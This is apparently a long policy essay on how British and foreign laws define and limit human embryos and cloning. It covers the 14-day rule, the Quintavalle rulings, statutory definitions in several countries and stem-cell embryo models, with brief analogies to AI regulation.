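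Right to Life UK, in the LifeNews article, cites an HFEA consultation in which 4,429 of 4,563 members of the public, or 97%, opposed making the Act easier to amend through secondary legislation, which ministers can pass with less parliamentary scrutiny than a new Act. The answers are relevant to the 14-day rule because the HFEA mentioned a longer embryo limit when introducing the question. But people chose whether to respond, so the figure does not show what most of the country thinks, and Thompson cites other evidence that a majority would accept an extension under robust regulation.

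The consultation raised the question of whether ministers should be able to change the limit by regulation. Only an Act of Parliament can change it now, so supporters of an extension have to win a public vote in Parliament. If ministers had that power, later extensions would need much less agreement, and a series of small ones could pass with little notice.

The best test is whether the new limit comes with a reason to stop there. Closure of the neural tube does not clearly provide a reason. De Los Angeles and colleagues propose that research should end at that point, whereas the Nuffield Council on Bioethics chose 30 days partly to give scientists more scope to study it. Participants in the public dialogue thought research should not continue once an embryo can feel pain, but the usual estimates place that ability months later, so this reason would also permit limits well beyond 30 days.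 The availability of donated tissue is a better reason, because it explains why scientists need whole embryos before day 28 and need them less afterwards. Even so, the Nuffield Council notes that access to such tissue is limited, and a future applicant could argue that the tissue is not good enough.

A 30-day limit would also lose some of the support that made 14 days possible. By day 30 of a normal pregnancy, an embryo's heart has started to beat, and the embryo is past both the end of twinning and the first trace of a nervous system. People who accepted 14 days because of either of those last two markers could not accept 30 for the same reason.

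On present evidence, the British process is closer to orderly revision. There is no known breach of the 14-day limit, which still binds, and the decision to change it belongs to Parliament. That judgement could change if Parliament adopts 30 days and scientists later learn to keep embryos alive that long. If they then ask for 45 days because the next two weeks are unexplored, and Parliament accepts that argument again, the dissenters of 1984 will have been right.

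### Setting a limit before anyone can reach it

The Warnock committee could easily recommend 14 days because no scientist had to abandon a project. The committee also faced less pressure from people who would lose by the decision. By 2024, some laboratories had a method, a research programme and a reason to want a longer limit, so any committee choosing a number had to do so under pressure from them.

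Early agreement also gave Britain time to get the HFEA's system of licences and inspections working before the limit started to matter. The disadvantage was that the Warnock committee could not know what research in the third and fourth weeks might offer, so it set the limit without weighing the loss of that research.

A limit on AI set well above what any developer can currently reach would probably be easier to pass, for the same reason. A clean record in its first years would be almost no evidence that developers would obey it once they could break it. Developers might also reach the limit in much less than 26 years, in which case the regulator would have to be ready almost as soon as the law passed.

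## What happened when cloning arrived by a method the law had not named?

Two provisions of Britain's 1990 embryo law depended on how scientists make or alter an embryo, and the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997 put both in doubt. Section 1(1) defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and included an egg in the process of fertilisation. Section 3(3)(d), a plain mechanism rule, said that no licence could authorise "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with one from a person or from another embryo. According to BioNews' *Never mind the law on cloning*, the drafters meant this clause to outlaw human cloning.

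### Why nuclear transfer met neither provision

Dolly's makers removed the nucleus from an unfertilised sheep egg and used an electric pulse to fuse the egg with a cell from another sheep's udder. Chemical signals then started the egg dividing.

If a scientist did the same with human cells, no sperm would be needed, because the body cell already carries all 23 pairs of chromosomes. The dividing egg might look and behave like any early embryo, but fertilisation would never have taken place, so the definition, read literally, would not cover it.

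The ban failed for a different reason. It applied to replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo, but nuclear transfer replaces the nucleus of an egg, and an embryo exists only once the new nucleus is in place. The drafters had pictured someone altering an existing embryo, so the clause did not cover cloning that started with an egg.

Pattinson and Kind (2017) note in *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* that the courts, like many school textbooks, described scientists taking the nucleus out of a body cell and putting it into the egg. In practice, scientists fuse the whole cell with the egg, so arguably nobody uses "a nucleus taken from a cell" at all. The judges overlooked this, but teenagers who re-argued the case in a mock Supreme Court noticed it and used it in their arguments.

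If a cloned embryo was not an "embryo" under the Act, the rest of the Act did not apply to it, and anyone could make one without a licence.

### The High Court and the emergency Act

By March 1997 the government and the HFEA, the licensing authority, were already taking legal advice on the problem. Their lawyers expected a court to consider the Act's purpose as well as its words. The HFEA announced that cloning needed a licence and that it would never grant one for treatment. This refusal was Britain's only barrier to the birth of a cloned baby for the next four years.

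The ProLife Alliance, a campaign group led by Bruno Quintavalle, asked the High Court to declare that the Act did not cover cloning. The group opposed cloning and hoped that a ruling that it was unregulated would force Parliament to ban it completely. On 15 November 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle) v Secretary of State*, Mr Justice Crane agreed that without fertilisation there was no embryo under the Act. He thought the government had a powerful argument, but he preferred the literal reading.

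Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who wanted to clone babies for infertile couples, then announced that he would do it in Britain. According to Hansard, the health minister Hazel Blears told the Commons that one reason for haste was that people from overseas intended to come to Britain to clone, though she did not name Antinori. The government introduced a bill on 21 November. The Lords passed it on 26 November and the Commons on 29 November, each in a single day, and it became law on 4 December, nineteen days after the judgment.

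The Department of Health's official notes, *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), explain that the Act made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo "created other than by fertilisation". Blears told MPs that the government had deliberately avoided naming cloning techniques so that the ban would include methods that people then thought impossible. The Act was still a mechanism rule, but unlike section 3(3)(d), which named a prohibited method, it named the one method that Parliament allowed and prohibited all others. It therefore covered parthenogenesis, in which an egg starts dividing without sperm, as well as Dolly's method.

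The bill was written in haste and left gaps. MPs asked about implanting a clone in an animal or an artificial womb, and Blears replied that the government would return to such questions if it lost its appeal. In the Lords, a speaker objected that the bill did not stop anyone from making a cloned embryo in preparation for implanting it. Blears also said that "embryo" had the same meaning in the bill as in the 1990 Act. On Mr Justice Crane's reading, the new offence would then have covered nothing, because an embryo under the 1990 Act always came from fertilisation and the offence applied only to embryos created in other ways.

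### The appeals

The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the High Court on 18 January 2002 in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, which removed that difficulty. The court read the words "if it is produced by fertilisation" into the definition, so the requirement that fertilisation be complete applied only to embryos produced that way. The judges accepted that a court may adopt a strained reading if the wording allows it and the law's clear purpose would otherwise fail.

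The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* in February 2003 and gave judgment on 13 March (2003 UKHL 13). All five judges found for the government. They relied on purposive interpretation, which means reading a statute by the legislature's aim where its literal words do not fit a new case. Lord Bingham said that a court should read a disputed provision in the context of the whole statute, and the statute in the context of the situation that led to it. He cited as an example a judge who had decided that a tape recording was a "document" under court rules because one of the main functions of a document is to supply information.

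Applying this approach, Lord Bingham held that Parliament had wanted to protect live human embryos outside the body. He read the words "where fertilisation is complete" as specifying when protection began, not how the embryo had to be made. *Purposive Interpretation and the Regulation of Technology* (Adcock and Beyleveld, 2007) describes how two of his colleagues reached the same result by other routes. Lord Steyn treated the reference to fertilisation as an illustration, though he could also have accepted the Court of Appeal's added words. Lord Millett thought the clause limited the Act to live human embryos without defining "embryo". The drafting gives his reading some support, because the definition begins "a live human embryo" and so uses the word "embryo" without explaining it.

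The judges then read the ban literally. Lord Bingham held that nuclear transfer does not replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell, because no embryo exists until the new nucleus is in the egg. The HFEA could therefore license cloning for research, and later did.

Reading the definition loosely and the ban strictly looks inconsistent, as *Never mind the law on cloning* concedes. It argues that Parliament opposed cloned babies, but not necessarily cloned embryos in a laboratory. After all, the 1990 Act allowed scientists to create embryos for research. Pattinson and Kind also argue that the clause may have been meant to protect embryos, since replacing an embryo's nucleus destroys that embryo, while nuclear transfer into an egg destroys none. This is less convincing, because the same Act let licensed researchers destroy embryos routinely. They argue more convincingly that the main evidence that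 section 3(3)(d) was meant to stop every kind of nuclear transfer is the section itself, and its words do not go that far.

### Did the ruling depend on what Parliament knew?

In *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, published in BioNews, Bruno Quintavalle disputes Lord Bingham's premise that Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos made without fertilisation because it "was unaware that the latter alternative was physically possible". Quintavalle calls this "complete rubbish". He writes that the Warnock report, the government's White Paper and the parliamentary debates had all mentioned cloning, and that Parliament would hardly have included section 3(3)(d) if it had never heard of the idea.

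He is largely right about the history. Blears herself had told MPs in 2001 that the Warnock committee had discussed cloning. The science had also gone further than Lord Bingham's premise implies. In 1986 the embryologist Steen Willadsen reported cloning sheep without fertilisation, by fusing cells from early embryos with unfertilised eggs whose nuclei he had removed. Dolly was a surprise because nobody had cloned a mammal from an adult's cell before.

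The ruling on the definition still holds after this correction. Even if every member of Parliament had read Willadsen's paper, it would be hard to explain why they would have strictly regulated ordinary embryos but left cloned ones with no licence, inspector or time limit. Quintavalle himself argues that Parliament wanted to ban cloning, which implies that it wanted the law to cover cloning.

His argument is stronger against the ruling on the ban. If Parliament knew that cloning could start from an egg, it may have meant to forbid that method, in which case the literal reading defeated its aim. But it may instead have written "a cell of an embryo" to leave that method open. Because the same knowledge supports both conclusions, it gives a court little reason to extend a prohibition beyond its wording when breaking it carries a prison sentence.

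Emily Jackson, a lawyer and HFEA member, pointed out in BioNews that judges may not ask what Parliament would have done had it foreseen a new technique, because that would amount to making law. The Lords instead asked what Parliament had not intended, and concluded that it had not meant to separate embryos by origin. There is little difference between the two questions. Kelly (2024), in *Applying Laws Across Time*, argues that judges sometimes "recast" a statute to deal with something new, treating it as if it had different words, but present the result as ordinary interpretation. People who relied on the actual words then lose fair notice, and the new reading applies to what they have already done. A scientist who cloned a human embryo in December 2001, relying on the High Court's ruling, would have learned in January that she had needed a licence all along.

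### If the Lords had ruled the other way

A ruling for the ProLife Alliance would have left the 2001 Act as the only law on cloned embryos. Laboratories could have made, kept and exported them freely, as long as nobody implanted one in a woman. This gap would probably not have lasted long, because Blears had promised that the government would regulate the field if it lost the case.

The Alliance might not have liked the result of a parliamentary vote on cloning. Both Houses had recently voted, by very large majorities, to allow embryo research aimed at treating serious disease, so Parliament would more likely have extended the licensing system to clones than banned them. Quintavalle's complaint that the judges had bypassed such a vote is only partly fair. Klotzko's *A cloning emergency in Britain* describes the regulations that the Lords approved in January 2001 as placing cloning squarely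 within the 1990 Act. Members had voted on the understanding that the Act applied, although they had not voted on the Act's definition of an embryo.

The government's victory left gaps in the statute. The Act counted its 14-day limit from the mixing of "gametes", egg and sperm, which never happens in cloning, so the count could not be applied to cloned embryos. Adcock and Beyleveld conclude that the Act therefore set no time limit for them, which seems too strong, since it separately forbade keeping any embryo once its primitive streak had appeared. The Act also required consent from the people who provided gametes, so the person whose skin cell a scientist cloned had no statutory right to refuse.

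The Court of Appeal had expected the HFEA to cover such gaps through licence conditions. Adcock and Beyleveld would have preferred the judges to treat nuclear transfer as a kind of fertilisation, and the egg and the body cell as gametes, so that the 14-day limit and the consent requirements applied. This reading is neat, but a scientist would be unlikely to realise from the Act that a body cell, such as a skin cell, counted as a gamete.

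The definition survived because the Act's aim was fairly clear and a regulator was already in place to handle the remaining problems. If Parliament banned a named method of training AI systems and developers switched to another, a court could extend the ban to the new method only if the statute made clear what danger Parliament had in mind. The literal reading of section 3(3)(d) suggests that a court might refuse to extend a prohibition even then.

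### The 2008 rewrite

Jackson warned in 2003 that further challenges might strain the words of the Act "beyond breaking point". One such challenge was already in the courts, over whether the HFEA could license tests to find an embryo whose tissue would match a sick sibling's. The Court of Appeal had just rejected it, and the Lords did too in 2005, again reading the Act broadly. BioNews' *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means* describes the Lords' decision as protecting the regulator's discretion.

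Parliament revised the law in 2008. The new definition of an embryo no longer required completed fertilisation, and it included an egg undergoing "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". The 14-day period now started on the day the process of creating the embryo began, so it could be counted for clones too. Parliament also deleted section 3(3)(d) and allowed ministers to extend the meaning of "embryo", "eggs", "sperm" and "gametes" by regulation as science developed.

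Adcock and Beyleveld had criticised this wording in draft as circular, since it explains an embryo as the result of a process that results in an embryo. They also doubted that an egg without a nucleus was still an "egg". If it was not, nuclear transfer might again fall outside the definition. Ministers can settle the second doubt with regulations. The circularity is more serious, because the Act leaves open what an embryo is, and only in this way avoids tying the definition to one method of creation.

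For implantation, Parliament took the opposite approach and wrote a closed list. The law allows only a "permitted embryo" to be placed in a woman, meaning one made from an egg from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes, with no alteration to its DNA. This rule replaced the 2001 Act and prohibits more. For example, the 2001 offence did not cover an embryo made by fertilisation with laboratory-grown sperm, but the new rule does because such an embryo is not on the list. But *Regulating embryo models in the UK* notes that the rule restricts only the implanting of "an embryo", so it does not apply to a structure that the law does not count as one.

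The two kinds of wording suit mistakes with different consequences. Too broad a definition of an embryo makes some scientists apply for a licence they should not have needed, whereas too narrow a ban on implantation may allow a child to be born from a method that nobody has judged safe. A closed list of permitted methods avoids the second mistake by prohibiting every new method in advance, including useful ones, so the law needs a procedure for adding to the list.

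### Adding a method to the list

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry their own small amount of DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in it can cause severe disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, or from an embryo made with it, into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria and has had its own nuclear DNA removed. The child has nuclear DNA from both parents and mitochondria from the donor. The procedure builds on the nuclear transfer techniques used in cloning, but it is not cloning, because the child's nuclear DNA is not a copy of any existing person's.

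An embryo made this way has altered DNA, so the 2008 list excluded it. But Parliament had also given ministers the power to add to the list eggs and embryos that had undergone a specified process to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. The power did not cover cloning or other genetic changes. Ministers used it in 2015, both Houses approved the regulations, and Britain became the first country to legislate for the treatment. The HFEA, which decides each patient's case, announced its first approval in June 2017, according to Pattinson and Kind. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born.

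Those doctors used the version of the treatment that starts with two fertilised eggs and moves the nuclear DNA of one into the other. On its face, section 3(3)(d) of the 1990 Act covered this, since it banned replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell with one from another embryo. The ban had not covered the method used to make Dolly, but if Parliament had kept it, it could have blocked this treatment, which does not clone anyone.

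## How did other countries define what they banned?

Other legislatures faced the same drafting problem as Britain's and chose different words. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed thirty countries and found that no two had identical rules on cloning. None permitted cloning to produce a child. Seventeen also did not permit cloning embryos for research. Up to thirteen might have, but some of the laws were unclear. Finland, Greece, Israel, Russia and Sweden seemed to allow research cloning only because of gaps in their legislation.

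Three kinds of laboratory embryo show how the definitions differ. A nuclear-transfer embryo, made by the method that produced Dolly the sheep, is almost a genetic copy of the person who supplied the body cell and, judging by animal experiments, might develop into a child. A stimulated egg is an unfertilised egg that a scientist has prompted to divide, usually with chemicals. It normally has two sets of chromosomes, both from the woman, but it is not a copy of her, because her genes were shuffled when the egg formed. It almost certainly cannot become a child, because some genes work only when they come from a father. Mouse embryos made this way die about halfway through pregnancy. A split embryo is one that a scientist has divided after ordinary fertilisation, and its parts can grow into identical twins.

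### Lists of methods

Japan's *Act on Regulation of Human Cloning Techniques* (2000) names nine types of "specified embryo", each defined by how it is made. It forbids placing four of these types in a womb, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. One of the four is the type made by the method that produced Dolly the sheep, the "fusion" of a human body cell with a human egg whose nucleus has been removed. The Act defines fusion to include moving a nucleus on its own, so the ban applies whether the scientist transfers the nucleus or the whole cell.

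Japan's Act covers nine types of specified embryo but prohibits implanting only four, which do not include split embryos or embryos made by nuclear transfer from an embryo's cell. Nudeshima (2001), in *Human Cloning Legislation in Japan*, objected that people regarded the Act as a ban on reproductive cloning although it did not prohibit implanting either type. The Act left these two types to ministerial guidelines, which barred implanting them only "for the present", as quoted in *Guidelines for handling embryos* (2006). A scientist must notify the minister before making a specified embryo, and defying the minister's orders carries at most one year in prison.

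The lighter treatment of splitting may have been deliberate. The Act's stated aim is to prevent the birth of someone "with the same gene structure as a certain individual", which suggests the drafters mainly feared copies of existing people. Twins made by splitting would be the same age, like natural twins.

The Act does not list stimulated eggs, and the guidelines cannot fill this gap because they apply only to the types the Act lists.

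The list also covers the form of mitochondrial donation that doctors in Newcastle performed, although it does not clone anyone. The procedure uses two fertilised eggs. Japan's Act counts an emptied one-cell embryo as an emptied egg, so the result is what the Act calls a "human embryonic nuclear transfer embryo". Moving the DNA between two eggs before fertilisation would serve the same medical purpose, but the result would apparently be an ordinary fertilised embryo.

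Australian states had shorter definitions with larger gaps. Gogarty notes in *What exactly is an exact copy?* (2003) that South Australia defined cloning as producing identical embryos "from the division of one embryo". This covered embryo splitting but not nuclear transfer, the method used to create Dolly. Western Australia required the copy to be "live born and viable", so on Gogarty's reading a scientist could lawfully clone a fetus as long as the pregnancy ended before birth.

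### The exact-copy problem

A legislature can instead define a clone by its genetic likeness to someone else. Germany's *Act for Protection of Embryos* (1990) punishes anyone who artificially causes a human embryo to develop "with the same genetic information" as another embryo, fetus or person. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

Read strictly, those words don't cover most clones made by nuclear transfer. A clone's mitochondrial DNA comes from the egg, so a man's clone would differ slightly from him. The German Ethics Council's *Stem cell research* (2014) puts the difference at 0.01 to 0.02% of the genome.

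Many German lawyers consider the difference in mitochondrial genes too small to matter. Others reply that these genes matter to health and interact strongly with those in the nucleus. *Legal regulation of research cloning in Germany*, from the bioethics reference centre DRZE, explains that the ban does not cover nuclear transfer if "same" means "identical".

The German Ethics Council rejects that reading, and it has the better argument. Cells acquire mutations as they divide, so even natural twins are not perfectly identical genetically, and a ban that required perfect identity would cover almost nothing. A strict reading would also make guilt depend on whose egg the scientist used. A scientist who used a stranger's egg would not break the law, but one who cloned a woman with her own egg might, as might one who cloned a man with his sister's egg, because siblings share their mother's mitochondrial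 DNA.

Reading "same" as "comparable" solves this problem, but the Council notes that nobody knows how much a scientist could change the donor's genes before transfer and still produce the "same" genetic information. A scientist might edit one gene and argue that the result was no longer a clone.

Several Australian definitions used "genetically identical" and had the same weakness. Gogarty thought courts would probably interpret the phrase according to its purpose, so he saw only a remote chance that a cloner would rely on the difference.

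Drafters elsewhere removed the doubt by adding a few words. A European protocol on cloning, which Pattinson and Caulfield quote, defines "genetically identical" as "sharing with another the same nuclear gene set", so mitochondrial DNA is irrelevant. Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002* calls a clone a "genetic copy" of another human, living or dead, and adds that copying the genes in the nucleus is enough. It also says the copy need not be identical, which makes it much harder to escape the ban by editing a gene.

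Australia's definition of a clone excluded embryos created by fertilisation, so that ordinary IVF embryos would not count. This would also have excluded split embryos, which start with fertilisation, so the drafters added a clause treating a split embryo as if it had not been created by fertilisation.

### Bans on any technique

Some laws use general words to cover methods that their drafters could not name. A Spanish law written before Dolly banned creating people by cloning or "any other procedure capable of originating several identical human beings". Pattinson and Caulfield think this clearly covers nuclear transfer. Finland legislated in 1999, two years after Dolly was announced, but still defined an embryo as cells "resulting from fertilisation". Its law covers nuclear transfer only through a separate ban on research aimed at cloning human beings, and that ban may not apply to cloning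 for research.

In the United States, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment stops the federal health department from funding research that destroys embryos or creates them for research. It defines an embryo as an organism derived by "fertilization, parthenogenesis, cloning, or any other means" from human gametes or from human cells with two sets of chromosomes. The definition covers all three test cases, and because it names parthenogenesis, it includes stimulated eggs that could never become children. Congress has to renew the amendment each year. *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), from the Southern Baptists' public policy arm, ERLC, lists it in both the House and Senate bills for 2026.

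The dispute in America was about the word "organism". In 1999 the health department's lawyers advised that stem cells taken from an embryo were not organisms. The government could therefore fund research on the cells, but not the destruction of the embryo that supplied them. The law's catch-all phrase covered every way of making an embryo, but someone still had to decide what counted as an organism.

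Canada's *Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2004) forbids anyone to create a human clone "by using any technique". It defines a clone as an embryo that, through laboratory manipulation, has a double set of chromosomes "obtained from a single" human being, fetus or embryo. The definition depends on where the chromosomes came from, not on how closely the embryo resembles anyone. Differences in mitochondrial DNA therefore don't matter, and editing a gene would not avoid the ban, because the edited chromosomes would still come from one person.

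Health Canada's *An Overview of Key Provisions of the Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2004), published within a month of the Act's passage, listed nuclear transfer, embryo splitting and parthenogenesis as prohibited cloning techniques. It added that the ban would apply to any technique invented later.

Canada's definition is wider than the ordinary meaning of cloning. Health Canada's *Prohibitions related to scientific research and clinical applications* (2020) describes clones as beings that share an "exact genetic code", but a stimulated egg does not share the woman's. Scientists may also one day be able to make both an egg and a sperm from one person's skin cells. The German Ethics Council observes that the resulting embryo would have one genetic parent but would not be a clone. It apparently would be a clone under the Canadian definition.

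Canada does count mitochondrial DNA in another part of the Act, which forbids heritable changes to the genome. There, "genome" means all the DNA in a cell, so the Act also bans mitochondrial donation, as Health Canada explains. If Canada had counted mitochondrial DNA in its definition of a clone, the cloning ban might not have covered most nuclear-transfer embryos.

### The potential test

The Dutch Embryo Act of 2002 defines an embryo as a cell, or a connected group of cells, with the capacity to grow into a human being. Belgium's 2003 law uses a very similar definition. Both define an embryo by its potential to develop, so they cover a split embryo, and a nuclear-transfer embryo if it could develop fully, but almost certainly not a stimulated egg.

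The Netherlands and Belgium shared a definition but adopted different policies. According to Pattinson and Caulfield, the Dutch Act prohibited creating embryos for research but provided for the ban's later repeal, while Belgium deliberately permitted research cloning.

The main difficulty is proving whether a new kind of embryo can become a child. The only conclusive test is to implant it and wait, which these laws are meant to prevent, so lawyers have to rely on animal experiments and on how the embryo behaves in its first days. AI regulators are better placed in this respect, because a developer can test a finished model's abilities before releasing it.

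Doubts about potential also affect ordinary IVF embryos, many of which have defects that will stop their development. A potential test read literally would leave those embryos unprotected, and a scientist might claim that a particular embryo had never been an embryo. Germany's 1990 Act also requires an embryo to be "capable of developing", but it partly addresses this problem by presuming that a fertilised egg meets the requirement during the first 24 hours, unless someone has established that it will not get past the one-cell stage.

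A test based on potential must also specify how much outside help it allows. Every embryo needs a womb, so the test must allow some. In 2009 scientists grew live mice from reprogrammed adult cells. They fused the two cells of an early mouse embryo, which gave it four copies of each chromosome, and injected the reprogrammed cells into it. The altered embryo formed only supporting tissue such as the placenta, and the injected cells formed the mouse. If the test allows that kind of help, then in principle any reprogrammed human skin cell could pass it.

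German law has two definitions of an embryo, which differ on embryos made by nuclear transfer. The Stem Cell Act of 2002 covers any human totipotent cell, one that could develop into an individual under the necessary conditions, however it arose. The German Ethics Council says this indisputably includes a nuclear-transfer embryo. The Embryo Protection Act refers to a fertilised egg or a totipotent cell "removed from an embryo". That covers embryo splitting, at least while the separated cells are still totipotent, but a nuclear-transfer embryo fits neither description.

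Most German lawyers avoid this difficulty by reading the word "already" in the Act as "also". The Act provides that an embryo "already means" a fertilised egg, so on their reading a fertilised egg is only one example of an embryo. Their opponents think the word only marks how early protection begins. The federal government pointed out the ambiguity in 1998. In 2014 the Council asked for one clear definition in both Acts, though it did not consider new legislation urgent.

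Pattinson and Caulfield warn against exaggerating the danger of such gaps, because courts will probably interpret old laws according to their purpose, as British judges did. The comparison with Britain is weaker than they suggest, since the British judges read only the definition broadly and took the prohibition literally. Germany's cloning ban is also a criminal law, and the German constitution forbids courts to extend criminal laws by analogy.

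Australia changed its definition after the Lockhart Review, which the 2002 Act had required, reported in December 2005. In 2006 Parliament allowed research cloning under licence but kept the ban on implanting a clone. The amended *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2022) defines an entity made without fertilisation as an embryo only if it has "the potential to develop up to, or beyond" the appearance of the primitive streak. This test does not apply to embryos made by fertilisation, so a defective IVF embryo is still an embryo under the Act.

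The primitive streak appears so early that a test based on it needs evidence that is much easier to obtain than evidence for a test based on birth. The lower threshold also covers more, and may include a human stimulated egg that could not become a child, since mouse embryos made from stimulated eggs can survive past the streak stage. Australia's regulator later had to apply the same definition to embryo models.

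The Act also provides that someone accused of implanting a clone cannot defend themselves by showing that it "could not have survived". They could still argue that it could never have reached the primitive streak, because then it would not have been an embryo.

### Brüstle and International Stem Cell Corporation

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had to decide how much potential to develop something needed to count as a human embryo. A 1998 EU directive bars patents on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos but does not define an embryo. Oliver Brüstle, a German neuroscientist, had patented a way of making nerve-cell precursors from embryonic stem cells, and Greenpeace challenged the patent.

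In *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011), the court held that fertilised eggs, nuclear-transfer embryos and stimulated eggs were all human embryos. It reasoned that the last two, though unfertilised, were "capable of commencing the process of development of a human being". This test required only that development could begin. A stimulated egg met it because it begins to divide much as a fertilised one does, even if it was bound to stop.

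International Stem Cell Corporation, an American company, had applied for British patents on stem cells from stimulated eggs. The British patent office refused them because of *Brüstle*. The company appealed to the High Court in London, arguing that its eggs could not become human beings because they lacked paternal DNA. It also amended its applications to exclude any further genetic manipulation that might make this possible.

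The High Court referred the question to the European court, which ruled in *International Stem Cell Corporation* (2014) that an unfertilised egg that has begun to develop counts as an embryo only if it has, in itself, "the inherent capacity of developing into a human being". National courts must decide, based on current scientific knowledge, whether an egg has that capacity.

The court presented this as a correction of fact. In 2011 it had relied on submissions suggesting that a stimulated egg could develop as a fertilised one does, and by 2014 the parties agreed that it could not. But the legal test had also changed, from the capacity to begin developing into a human being to the capacity to complete that development. The 2014 test is better suited to a law that protects embryos because they may become people. *Brüstle* had denied patents on cells whose production destroyed nothing that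 could become a person, although it did not ban the research.

The new test is harder to apply, because its result can change as the science advances. In 2022 scientists in China reported that a mouse had been born from a single unfertilised egg after they edited the chemical marks that distinguish maternal from paternal genes. If the technique worked in humans, an unedited egg would still lack the capacity "in itself" to develop into a human being, but an edited one might have it. A patent examiner would have to decide which kind of egg an application covered.

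### How the definitions compare

In the table, "yes" means the law restricts the embryo through a prohibition, a licensing requirement or a loss of funding. The entries for stimulated eggs assume that the eggs keep two sets of chromosomes and cannot become children.

| Law | Nuclear-transfer embryo | Stimulated egg | Split embryo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2000 | Yes, but weaker rules if the nucleus comes from an embryo | No | Yes, mainly through guidelines |
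| Germany, Embryo Protection Act | Disputed | Probably not | Yes |
| United States, funding rider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, 2002 | Yes, as a clone | Probably, under a ban on embryos made without fertilisation | Yes, as a clone |
| Australia, since 2006 | Yes, if it could reach the primitive streak | Probably, on the same condition | Yes, as a clone |
| Netherlands and Belgium | Yes, if it could become a human being | Probably not | Yes |

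South Australia's definition was the most clearly under-inclusive, because it missed the method that had caused worldwide concern. Japan's is under-inclusive if the law's purpose is to prevent every kind of cloned child, but less so if the purpose is to prevent copies of existing people. Both definitions are fairly certain to apply, because a scientist can compare a planned procedure with the statute. The same comparison also shows scientists which procedures the law does not prohibit.

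The American and Canadian definitions are over-inclusive if the aim is to prevent the birth of clones, since both cover stimulated eggs. A legislator who objects to making any human organism for research would not see that as a fault. Over-inclusion has milder consequences in the United States, where a laboratory loses federal money but may continue with private funds, than in Canada, where a scientist risks ten years in prison.

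Canada's definition is both broad and precise, although Schuett expected a broader definition to be less precise. It depends on whether an embryo's chromosomes came from one source, a fact about the experiment that a laboratory can usually establish. Germany's cloning ban may be narrower, but lawyers were still arguing about how it applied to nuclear transfer 24 years after Parliament passed it. The ban uses the word "same", which requires a judgement about how much difference matters.

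The Dutch and Belgian definitions match the moral concern about potential most closely, and they exclude stimulated eggs without a specific exemption. Under them, however, a scientist working on a new kind of embryo may be unable to find out in advance whether the law applies. Australia's definition reduces that uncertainty by using an earlier stage of development, but it probably covers some embryos that could never be born.

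The breadth of Canada's law also made it harder to adjust. Its ban on heritable changes still covered mitochondrial donation in 2024, whereas Australia had added licences for the treatment in 2022. Australia's law now requires a review every seven years, though a review need not lead to a rewrite. The Independent Review Committee's *Report of the independent review of the Prohibition of Human Cloning*, from a review chaired by the former judge Peter Heerey, recommended keeping the law's basic structure and clarifying the details.

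## What did embryo models do to laws written for normal development?

A cloned embryo skips fertilisation, but it still starts as a single egg and passes through the usual stages in order. Scientists build an embryo model, by contrast, from many stem cells, and it can start partway through development, lack whole tissues or miss a stage. This creates a problem for both the 14-day rule and the definitions of an embryo that the rule depends on.

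### How far the models have got

A cell's fate in an embryo depends largely on its position and on chemical signals from its neighbours. Stem cells respond to the same signals, so if a scientist supplies the right ones and confines the cells in a suitable space, the cells sort themselves into layers and cavities. "Naive" stem cells can produce all three cell types of a blastocyst, including those that later form the placenta and yolk sac, whereas "primed" stem cells are more developed and mainly form the body's own tissues.

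In 2014 Warmflash and colleagues grew human stem cells in patches of a fixed size and shape and added BMP4, a signalling protein. According to *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features* (Aach and colleagues, 2017), the cells formed the three layers that give rise to every organ, along with a recognisable primitive streak, though the streak was circular like the patch rather than straight like an embryo's. Cells grown without the patches did not do this. A patch of cells was plainly not an intact embryo, so the experiment did not break the 14-day rule.

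Models of the whole blastocyst, called blastoids, followed in 2021. José Polo's team at Monash University in Melbourne reprogrammed adult skin cells into "iBlastoids", hollow structures that resembled a blastocyst five or six days after fertilisation, according to Scimex's *Australian-led international research team generates the first model of early human embryos*. At about the same time, another group reported making blastoids from pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any cell type in the body.

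NexoScience's *Human blastoid models* (2026) reports that none of four kinds of human blastoid fully matched a map of more than 14,000 cells from real embryos. Two kinds produced all three main cell types, but in the others many cells did not resemble any cells in an embryo, and one kind lacked a cell type.

By 2023 several teams had built embryo models of stages after the blastocyst. *Concept Overview* (2024), from California's stem cell agency, CIRM, lists five 2023 papers on models of implantation and later stages. One describes a "complete" model of a human embryo at day 14, and another a model that reached the start of organ formation.

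*Human stem cell-based embryo models*, a white paper that more than forty researchers published in March 2026, is more cautious about these results. It concludes that complete human models have not developed past the start of gastrulation, at about day 14, and that they form rarely and vary in shape. Some teams have developed blastoids further and obtained features of later embryos, but nothing comparable to the best mouse models, which have beating hearts and the beginnings of a brain. Monkey blastoids have gone through gastrulation without forming organs.

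Partial human models develop more advanced features than the most complete models because they leave out much of the embryo. Gastruloids, which lack the supporting tissues that become the placenta and yolk sac, imitate roughly days 14 to 21. *Advocating distinct regulatory paths for embryos and embryo-like structures* (Cave, 2025) describes "trunk-like structures" in which the future spinal cord grows alongside the tissue that becomes muscle and bone, as happens in an embryo at around day 28.

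### A nervous system without a primitive streak

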